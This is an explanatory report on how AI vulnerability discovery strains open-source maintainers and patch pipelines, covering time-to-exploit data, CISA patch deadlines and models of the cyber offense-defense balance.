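A CVE record is much more useful when it includes a flaw's severity and the versions affected, because companies' scanning tools use this information to find vulnerable software. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that adds these details, decided to stop analyzing every record. The number of records without a severity score had already been rising for years. HeroDevs, which sells support for old software, cites a finding by the company Sonatype that this number grew 37-fold in five years while the total number of records doubled. The share without a score therefore grew about 18-fold.

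Analyzing only the most important records makes sense when there isn't time for all of them, but someone has to choose those records before anyone has analyzed them. This also leaves more of the analysis to users. A company may not notice that it needs a patch if its scanner can't match an unanalyzed record to the software the company runs.

Maintainers can't easily reduce the load by leaving minor flaws out of the CVE catalog. Stenberg writes that the curl project considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but another organization could then assign the CVE numbers through the program's appeals process.

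### Why companies fixed their own code faster

Repair went much faster where companies fixed their own software. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. That is roughly 30 times the rate of known patches for the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing code they owned, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

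A company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to write a report that will convince a stranger, wait for a reply or agree on a publication date. It knows how it uses the code, so it can quickly tell whether an attacker could reach the flaw. It can order paid staff to fix it, and the repair has to work only on the company's own systems. Curl, by contrast, runs on hundreds of operating systems, and a hasty change could break software its maintainers don't know about.

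However, the comparison exaggerates the difference in speed. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers took part, and 700 companies that each fixed three flaws would produce the same total. The customers also chose which flaws to fix and may have started with the easiest. Anthropic also doesn't say how many flaws the tool found, so the share repaired is unknown. Still, the figure shows that people can repair large numbers of AI-found flaws when they have the time and control the code.

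### Paying for more people

The total work is not very large by the software industry's standards. Anthropic's 21 reports a day come to about 150 a week. If each took a skilled engineer one working day, 30 full-time engineers could keep up. But the reports concern 680 projects, and an engineer who knows one of them may be little help with another. Only a project's maintainers can approve a change, so hiring people elsewhere doesn't remove that limit.

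Funding therefore seems most useful when it pays existing maintainers or gives them helpers who stay long enough to learn the code. OpenAI's Patch the Planet program takes the second approach. OpenAI says security engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that its engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. A proposed change saves maintainers more work than a bare report, though they still have to review it. The initial effort, which involved dozens of engineers, may not last.

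Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers process reports. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models, which helps only if they have time to use it. The PHP Foundation, which pays some members of PHP's security team, is asking the businesses that depend on PHP for sponsorship.

Anthropic also agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. This keeps a small team from being overwhelmed, but the flaws Anthropic has not yet reported remain just as exploitable. Each month of delay is riskier now that different parties find the same flaws more often.

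### AI triage and repair

Models could take over some of the work that now delays reports. The Apache Software Foundation has built a scanning system that any of its open-source projects can use. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, a light tier of models does the high-volume filtering. Models could also merge duplicate reports. Anthropic found more than a thousand duplicates in its own ledger months after it began reporting.

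Reports are already getting easier to confirm. Stenberg says AI-assisted reports often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, which used to be hard for reporters to write. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit. But Stenberg finds the reports far too long and says models still can't tell when a bug is a vulnerability.

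Repair is harder to automate. Some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to analyze the problem and write the fix themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts rejected about 40% of the AI patches that had passed every automatic check, so maintainers will have to read each patch until newer models prove more reliable.

This limits how much automatic patching can achieve. Suppose a typical report takes a maintainer six hours: two to confirm the flaw, two to write a patch, and two to review and release it. If a model writes the patch instantly, the maintainer can handle 50% more reports. But Anthropic's reports outnumber known patches by more than six to one. If every report needed a fix, closing that gap would mean cutting human time per report by about 85%, from six hours to under one. Eliminating any one step would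 save only two hours, so confirmation and review would have to get faster as well.

OSS Scanner avoids Anthropic's own bottleneck by skipping the company's human review and leaving maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff and partners had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already have too many reports, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified serious ones. It is therefore least useful to the projects with the longest queues. Even curl, which volunteered, may leave if the findings remain as trivial as they have been so far.

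### Deadlines and early warnings

A shorter deadline moves serious flaws forward in the queue, but it doesn't give anyone more time, and it is hardest on small teams. In the queue model above, a team that can handle 10 reports a month keeps its average turnaround under 90 days as long as fewer than 9.7 arrive each month. With a 30-day limit, that threshold falls to 9, or 7% fewer. For a volunteer who can handle only two a month, it falls from 1.7 to 1, a drop of 40%. Anthropic's exceptions for flaws that are slow to fix should help, and so should the guidance and patches it includes with its reports.

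OpenAI's plan covers a small number of critical flaws in widely used software. It grew out of the two-month response to flaws in PHP that OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) explains the plan's five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and prepare a fix, using models to look for ways around the fix. They then bring in governments and give a head start to organizations that must adapt the fix or set up other protections. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators. After the patch is out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps users install the patch.

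The maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early. OpenAI suggests that they consider whether an organization protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Early notice could greatly reduce the number of users exposed on the day a patch appears, but each additional organization might leak the flaw. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 organizations and 63% with 100.

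A two-month response also depends on nobody else using the flaw in the meantime. In the PHP case, OpenAI's partner Calif found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. Under the plan, responders should reconsider their schedule if a flaw leaks or attackers start using it. Such a response also takes many people's time, which is reasonable for a flaw that threatens much of the web but impossible for the thousands of reports in the ordinary queue.

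## Patch latency: the race between installing a fix and exploiting the flaw

A fix protects users only once it is installed on their machines. Patch latency is the time it takes to write, release and install the fix. For the owner of the phone with Larkpix, this took 110 days.

| Stage | Days | Length | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 0 to 40 | 40 days | maintainer |
| Releasing the new Larkpix | 40 to 47 | 7 days | maintainer |
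| Releasing the new messaging app | 47 to 75 | 28 days | phone maker |
| Installing it | 75 to 110 | 35 days | owner |

The maintainer's backlog mainly lengthens the first stage. If a model had written the fix on day 1 and the later stages had taken just as long, the phone's owner would have received it 39 days sooner. But attackers would still have had 70 days to study the public fix before it reached this phone.

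The length of the release stage depends partly on the software maker's schedule. Microsoft releases most Windows patches once a month, so a finished fix can wait for weeks, but outsiders can't see it in the meantime. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can see a fix before it is released. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, examined 18 Firefox patches and found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release that contained it. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

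### What time to exploit measures

Time to exploit is the time from a chosen starting event to the first known attack that uses the flaw. It measures attackers' speed, as patch latency measures defenders'. Published figures for time to exploit differ by months, mostly because they are based on different starting events and samples of flaws.

Suppose attackers first used the Larkpix flaw on day 60. The time to exploit can correctly be measured as 20 days from when the fix appeared in the source code, 13 days from when the corrected Larkpix came out with its CVE record, or −15 days from the phone maker's update, which came after the first attack.

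Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures the time to exploitation from the release of the patch. The following averages come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
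| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The average can be negative because Mandiant includes zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 sample were zero-days and 41 were N-days. A rising share of zero-days can lower the average even if nobody exploits patched flaws any faster. For example, if attacks start an average of 10 days before the patch for zero-days and 30 days after it for N-days, an equal mix averages 10 days, while a mix with 80% zero-days averages −2 days.

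The number of zero-days can't explain the whole decline, since Charrier and colleagues counted fewer in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. A larger share of zero-days could explain it, as could earlier attacks on each one. The dates are also rough, with a large uncertainty relative to an average of one week. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the date of first exploitation often goes unpublished, or that companies give only the month or quarter.

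An average of −7 days therefore doesn't measure how long users have to install a patch. Figures for N-days alone are more useful for that. Xiao and colleagues report that, in an analysis Mandiant published in 2020, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. For 2023, Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were most likely to exploit an N-day within a month of the patch, and exploited nearly all of the 41 within six months. N-day exploitation seems to have become faster, but by much less than the fall from 63 days to −7 suggests.

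VulnCheck measures time to exploitation from the date the CVE record is published, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) describes as a proxy for when defenders often learn of a flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the publication date fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

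These times are much longer than Mandiant's partly because VulnCheck includes every flaw whose exploitation was first detected in the period, however old the flaw is. A flaw published in 2021 and first seen in an attack in 2026 counts as five years. Late detection lengthens the times further.

Garrity also counted flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. So by June 2026, AI had not visibly increased the number of new flaws that attackers exploited quickly.

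deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, writes for Google that the window between disclosure and exploitation has largely vanished. In VulnCheck's data there was no window for 23% of the exploited flaws, but half of them took 80 days or more. A defender can't take much comfort from the median, however, because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use first.

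### How long organizations take to install patches

The best data on patch installation concern flaws that attackers are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. In its annual report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon tracks how fast organizations fix them.

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organizations. These organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. According to CPO Magazine, the data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so the AI models of 2026 did not cause the decline.

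The security company Qualys gave Verizon over a billion repair records, each for one instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% had no prospect of repair soon. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days.

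The nine-day and 43-day medians can both be right, because an organization has fully patched a flaw only when it has patched its last machine. Suppose each machine independently has a 50% chance of getting the patch in any nine-day period. The median organization with 20 such machines would then need about 44 days to finish. The nine-day figure presumably also excludes instances that are still open. To forecast exposure, the share of instances still open on a given day is more informative than either median.

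Abbasi blames the decline on the number of instances, which rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year, though some of the increase may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light", a limit on how fast repair can go when it depends on human approval. But the same figures imply that organizations closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. That is a 59% increase, so capacity grew quickly, but the number of instances grew faster, by 78%. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap.

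*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. That is more than double the 2025 total and about 50% above FIRST's June forecast for the whole year. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches.

Installing fixes takes less work than the number of flaws suggests, because one Windows update can fix hundreds of them. The increase may also slow down. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in November that the surge in patches had peaked.

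### From patch to exploit

David Brumley and three colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008) that a program could derive exploits from some of Microsoft's patches. They warned about staggered updates, which reach some users days before others, because an attacker who received a patch early could use it to attack people still waiting for it.

For years this danger was mostly theoretical, because comparing two versions of a program and building an exploit usually took a specialist weeks, so software makers had time to roll out updates slowly. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks to appear.

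Xiao and colleagues then tested how much of this work models could do. For Firefox, the models received the source code change but not the maintainers' test for it. For the Windows kernel, they had no source code, only the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notice. Each model had three tries at each stage. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
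|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first flaw | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws the model exploited | 8 | 8 |
| Most exploits by any other model | 2 | 0 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. If the model had started when that first fix became public, it would have had an exploit 18 days before users could install the corrected browser. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each.

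These exploits would not have been complete attacks. The Firefox test used only the engine that runs web-page code, so an attacker might still have to escape the browser's other protections. The Windows flaws give full control of a computer only to someone who can already run programs on it, so an attacker would have to break in first. An attacker must also find victims and deliver the exploit to them.

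Companies often postpone patches for flaws that seem hard to exploit. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and fully exploited at least one whose exploitation Microsoft had rated unlikely. Ratings based on what human researchers can do are therefore becoming a less reliable reason to delay a patch.

A working exploit doesn't always lead to attacks. Help Net Security reports that 72% of the 2023 flaws with a public exploit or demonstration had no known attacks. Mandiant found that the difficulty of exploiting a flaw and the value of the target mattered more than publicity. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin but took much longer to exploit one in Fortinet's network equipment because they had to defeat several memory protections. If models make difficult exploits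 easier, attackers will have less reason to ignore flaws like Fortinet's.

Attackers have apparently begun using AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a report that someone used hundreds of agents to exploit such flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

### An exploit after one day instead of thirty

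How much a faster exploit matters depends on how many users have installed the patch by the time it arrives. Suppose 10% of users never install a patch, and half of the remaining unpatched users install it every *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after release is

10% + 90% × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

| Exploit arrives | Exposed if h = 10 days | Exposed if h = 5 days | Exposed if h = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
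| day 1 | 94% | 88% | 55% |
| day 7 | 65% | 44% | 11% |
| day 30 | 21% | 11% | 10% |

With the slowest installation, more than four times as many users are exposed to an exploit that arrives on day 1 as to one that arrives on day 30. Installing twice as fast nearly halves exposure to the day-30 exploit but hardly reduces exposure to the day-1 exploit. To keep exposure to the day-1 exploit at 21%, half of the remaining users would have to install the patch in each eight-hour period.

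Patching quickly still helps after an exploit appears, because attackers can't reach everyone at once. If the exploit appears on day 1, a user who updates on day 3 is exposed to it for two days, and one who updates on day 30 is exposed for 29.

The organizations in Qualys's data were slower than any of these examples. They still had 35% of instances unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw as exploited, and attacks had begun before that listing. Even Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is probably faster than most current practice.

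Cosandal and colleagues show that defenders can be worse off even if AI speeds up both sides equally. In their main model, attackers who know of a flaw attract others until defenders patch it. If each attacker attracts new ones at a rate λ and leaves at a rate θ after exploiting the flaw, the number of attackers grows at the rate λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if λ − θ is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover a flaw and their spare patching capacity (the rate at which they can patch flaws minus the rate at which new flaws appear).

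For example, suppose λ is 3 per month and θ is 2, so growth is 1. If both of the defenders' rates are 2, they keep up. If AI then doubles λ and both of the defenders' rates but leaves θ alone, growth rises to 6 − 2 = 4. The defenders' rates also rise to 4, but they now only equal growth, which is not enough. In the paper's own example, patching keeps up but discovery falls behind.

No real flaw has infinitely many victims, so the infinite result is best read as a warning about rare flaws that stay unpatched for a very long time. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version in which attackers gradually lose interest. Their main result is still a reason to measure how quickly defenders discover flaws as well as how quickly they patch them, since faster patching can't compensate for slow discovery once the number of attackers grows quickly enough.

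### The costs of hurrying

Some devices can't be patched quickly, or at all. Chauvin points out that internet-connected devices and infrastructure equipment rarely get updates, that some old devices have no way to receive them, and that manufacturers stop supporting others. Industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance windows or have to run without interruption. Attackers can learn from a new patch how to break into these devices, which remain unprotected. deSouza recommends other protections where patching isn't feasible, such as cutting the device off from public networks. The device may then lose functions its owner needs.

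Testing a patch before installing it can prevent an expensive failure. Suppose a company estimates that a faulty patch would cost it $1 million and a break-in $10 million, and that a week of testing would remove a 2% chance of a fault. Testing saves $20,000 on average, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.2%. When exploits took a month to appear, the chance was often lower than that. It may now be higher for a server that anyone on the internet can reach, but a week of testing could still make sense for a machine deep inside a company's network.

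In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. A software maker can limit such damage by sending each update to a small share of machines first. But Brumley and his colleagues warned about this kind of staggered release, because attackers can study the update while everyone else waits for it. A delay of a few hours would be long enough to catch an update that crashes machines immediately, and would give attackers much less time than a rollout over several weeks.

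Installing every update immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes add malicious code to a library that other programs use. deSouza describes a conflict between updating shared libraries immediately and keeping versions that a company already trusts. For emergencies, deSouza advises approving temporary measures in advance, such as blocking public access to a system while staff check the permanent fix. This lets a company decide to reduce exposure, perhaps within minutes, without waiting for the decision to install a patch, which may take days.

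In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, write that the outages suggest the rush to patch is itself breaking systems.

Timing alone can't show that a patch caused an outage, since large organizations also have failures in ordinary weeks. To estimate how often hurried patching does damage, researchers would need to know how many patches organizations installed that month and how many of those patches caused a failure.

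### Official deadlines

The disclosure deadlines set by Project Zero and Anthropic put pressure on the people who write fixes. Governments can set deadlines for installing them. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal civilian agencies how quickly to repair flaws. CISA warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The directive updates two earlier ones and lets agencies postpone repairs of less risky flaws so that they can make the most urgent repairs sooner.

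The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or partial control. The following table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Other factors present | Known to be exploited | Not known to be exploited |
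|---|---|---|
| None, or total control only | 14 days | next major upgrade |
| Exposed only, or automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable and total control | 3 days* | 60 days |
| Exposed and total control | 3 days* | 14 days |
| Exposed and automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| All three | 3 days* | 3 days |

In the cases marked with an asterisk, the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in, because a patch stops new attacks through the flaw but doesn't remove earlier intruders.

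Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt these timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for the companies it oversees to adopt matching rules. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will treat them as a standard for every organization. Wiley also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are exploiting but CISA hasn't yet listed.

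A three-day deadline is ambitious compared with Verizon's median of 43 days, although that figure covers all kinds of organizations and every flaw in the catalog. But three days is still longer than the hours Mythos Preview needed to build exploits. In most rows of the table, the shortest deadline applies only after CISA knows of an attack. The exception is an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control, which agencies must repair within three days even if nobody has exploited it. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within a day, that rule is the most useful one in the table because it doesn't depend on a known attack.

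Postponing the other repairs is reasonable as long as attackers use few of the flaws available to them. Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to its catalog in 2025, while about 4,000 new vulnerabilities received a critical rating. He thinks attackers don't exploit more of them mainly because they lack the time. AI could save them time and also let them automate more attacks. Agencies have 14 days to fix an exposed flaw that gives total control, but only three if attackers can automate the attack. As models improve, agencies could therefore face many more three-day deadlines, even if the number of flaws stays the same.

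## Offense-defense balance: the arguments and the evidence

A forecast of whether attackers or defenders will gain has to combine discovery, exploitation, supply, repair and installation. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the offense-defense balance mainly as the ratio of resources that attackers and defenders need to succeed. This ratio varies between pairs of opponents, so AI could help Google against a criminal group but help the same group against a small hospital. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no single answer to whether AI will favor attack or defense.

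### The case that defenders win in the end

Chauvin expects defenders to find so many flaws that attackers eventually run out of zero-days, but after a difficult 2026 and 2027. deSouza also expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, and calls the transition a critical window of risk.

The argument holds only if serious flaws can be mostly exhausted, defenders search first, reported flaws get fixed, and the fixes get installed. Small shortfalls at these steps compound, so if each step succeeded for 90% of the flaws that reached it, defenders would close off only 66% of all flaws (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and attackers could still use the rest.

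Estimates of how quickly flaws run out vary widely. Withers doubts that they will run out at all in complex software, at least as people write it now, and expects stronger tools to keep finding more. He also argues that ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more program, while the best AI models do better the longer they run. For example, a company with 1,000 programs and $10 million to search them can spend $10,000 on each, but an attacker with $100,000 can spend ten times as much searching just one.

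This objection is weaker for shared software, because one organization can pay to search a popular library and every user benefits from the repairs. Falling prices also weaken the objection. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a search that only a rich attacker can afford today should soon be cheap for defenders. The objection is stronger for a company's own custom software, which nobody else will pay to search.

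Defenders can search first if they scan code before releasing it. For software already in use, they need a head start, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months. Even finding a flaw first may not be enough. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that an autonomous research agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days.

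Companies that own their code can usually get reported flaws fixed. Open-source projects have more trouble doing so. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to them.

Installing patches may be the weakest step in defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that optimistic accounts describe well-equipped companies, while most companies, which it calls trailing-edge organizations, rely heavily on old software and have too few security staff. A new patch can make these organizations less safe until they install it, because it can reveal the flaw to attackers.

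In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) imagine that organizations could eventually use AI to find and patch flaws in the products they buy, without waiting for the vendor. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether such patches would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable for them. Trailing-edge organizations would probably be the last to manage this.

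The four premises are therefore most plausible for software that a rich company writes, scans before release and updates automatically, and least plausible for an old device that nobody maintains. Even if the long-run argument is right about new software, many people could remain exposed for as long as they keep their old equipment.

### The case for attackers

The National Academies begin with the familiar argument that attackers need only one flaw. If an organization has 500 machines and each independently has a 99% chance of being fully patched, the probability that at least one is exposed is 99.3%. Patching most machines therefore doesn't eliminate exposure, although exposure doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

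Making attackers' labor cheaper may matter more than finding new zero-days. Chauvin points out that weakly defended small targets have been fairly safe because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. Suppose a criminal's time is worth $50 an hour, and breaking into a small clinic takes 20 hours and brings in $2,000, for a profit of $1,000. If the same 20 hours spent on a large company would bring in $50,000, the criminal will choose the company. If an AI agent can do the work for $100, the criminal can attack both, along with thousands of other clinics.

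Chauvin guesses that AI intrusions could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more. He gives no calculation, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on undiscovered flaws. An agent can write a convincing email to each person in a victim's address book, or adapt to an unusual computer setup that would have stopped ordinary malware. Chauvin therefore expects AI intrusions to remain a problem long after software flaws become scarce. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has already seen government-backed and criminal groups use teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

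Withers applies the argument to military cyberattacks. Sophisticated attacks can take months and thousands of hours of work to prepare, which helps explain why cyberattacks played a fairly small part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI did all of this work, a government could prepare an attack when it needed one instead of guessing its targets months ahead. An autonomous program inside a secure network would also need less contact with its controllers, and defenders often catch intruders by noticing that contact.

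Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. A criminal whose agent fails at one hospital can try the next, but patients may suffer if a hospital's defensive agent wrongly disconnects a machine.

AI gives defenders cheap labor too. Withers notes that it can watch a large network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack, and that defenders can share what they learn more openly than attackers can. These advantages help most where someone has set up the monitoring, so they help less at a clinic with no security staff.

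### Where the experts stand

Withers wrote in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. He thought rising running costs, fully automated attacks and unreliable models could reverse this. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the judgment is his own. He gives more space to the attackers' case because a reversal would have serious consequences, which doesn't necessarily mean he finds the evidence for it stronger.

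The National Academies expect attackers to gain first, because AI can compress their research and preparation into fewer steps. They think defenders may recover later. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies' report, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker. The report compares the present to the late 1990s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them.

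Adkins, Evron and Schneier are the most worried about the near term. They write that AI agents threaten to "completely" tip a balance that already favored attackers. But they describe a possible recovery in four overlapping phases. AI first makes individual researchers more productive, then companies make finding flaws routine, then developers make it part of writing software, and finally organizations themselves repair the software they run. They call all of this speculation.

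These experts mostly agree that attackers are likely to gain first and that defenders could recover, but they differ more on how likely that recovery is. Only Chauvin gives years for the transition, so the other forecasts would be hard to score.

### Models of growing investment

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this order of events. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides often helps attackers while investment is low and helps defenders once it is high.

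As a simplified example, suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share *f* of them. Defenders repair everything they find, so attackers can use a flaw only if they found it and defenders missed it. The probability of this is *f*(1 − *f*) for each flaw.

| Share each side finds | Expected flaws only attackers have | Chance attackers have at least one |
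|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

Until each side finds half the flaws, more searching by both mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders haven't found. After that, it mostly lets defenders find flaws that attackers already have. This turning point doesn't depend on the number of flaws, but large programs are much harder to defend. With 1,000 flaws, both sides would have to find 99.98% of them to bring the attackers' chance of having a flaw the defenders missed back down to 18%.

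The example assumes independent searches, equal effort and instant repair. Attackers do worse than the table suggests if both sides run similar models and find the same flaws, and better if repair is slow. The turning point still helps to interpret Chauvin's guess that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they searched. If that is right, more searching by both sides should now help defenders of that code. Software that nobody has searched is still near the top of the table, where more searching helps attackers.

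In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) also argued for using mathematics in this debate. To represent possible advances in technology, they changed the inputs to models of phishing, vulnerability discovery, and the race between patching and exploitation.

The share of users exposed to an exploit depends on how much exploit writing speeds up relative to patch installation. In the earlier example, where half of the remaining users patched every 10 days, 21% of users were still exposed when the exploit arrived on day 30. If exploit writing and installation both become twice as fast, the exploit arrives on day 15 and 21% are still exposed. But if exploit writing becomes 30 times as fast and installation only twice as fast, the exploit arrives on day 1, when 88% are exposed.

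### When both sides speed up

An equal speed-up does no harm in that example, but it can do harm in Cosandal and colleagues' October 2026 model of attackers who gather around an unpatched flaw.

Defenders discover each flaw at a rate *a* and have spare patching capacity *s* (their patching rate minus the rate of new flaws). Attackers find the flaw independently at a rate λ<sub>0</sub>. As before, each one attracts others at a rate λ and leaves after one exploit at a rate θ, so growth is *k* = λ − θ. The expected number of exploits before the flaw is patched is

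(θλ<sub>0</sub> / *k*) × [(1/*k*) × (*as* / ((*a* − *k*)(*s* − *k*)) − 1) − 1/*a* − 1/*s*].

This holds only while *a* and *s* are both greater than *k*. As either one falls toward *k*, the denominator approaches zero and the expected number grows without limit.

The first two rows below are the paper's own example. The other two apply the same formula to different assumptions.

| What doubles | Attacker growth (*k*) | Defenders' discovery (*a*) | Spare patching (*s*) | Expected exploits per flaw |
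|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attackers' arrival and attraction, defenders' discovery and patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no finite value |
| All of those and the exploit rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All of those and the rate of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the second row, both sides' discovery rates have doubled, so defenders still have a 38% chance of finding a flaw first. But attackers' growth rises almost fourfold, because attraction doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the exploit rate stays at 0.25, so defenders' discovery falls behind.

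The third row shows how much this result depends on holding the exploit rate fixed. If attackers also exploit flaws twice as fast, the expected number of exploits per flaw falls to 6.6, because attackers leave sooner and attract fewer others. That seems too optimistic, since real attackers often reuse an exploit against many victims. In the last row, where every rate doubles, the number of exploits per flaw returns to 34, but attacks per month double because developers add flaws twice as fast.

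The model therefore shows that equal speed-ups can hurt defenders, not that they usually do, and that the outcome depends on which rates AI changes. Its result about how defenders should spend their money is more dependable. If a unit of discovery and a unit of patching cost the same, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare patching capacity. Paying for more scanning does little good while maintainers have no spare capacity.

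### A natural experiment with Project Glasswing

The most direct evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, which treats Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. Mosk compared the change in disclosures at firms that got early access to Mythos Preview with the change at firms that did not. For example, if disclosures tripled at firms with early access and rose by half at the others, the estimated effect of early access would be a doubling.

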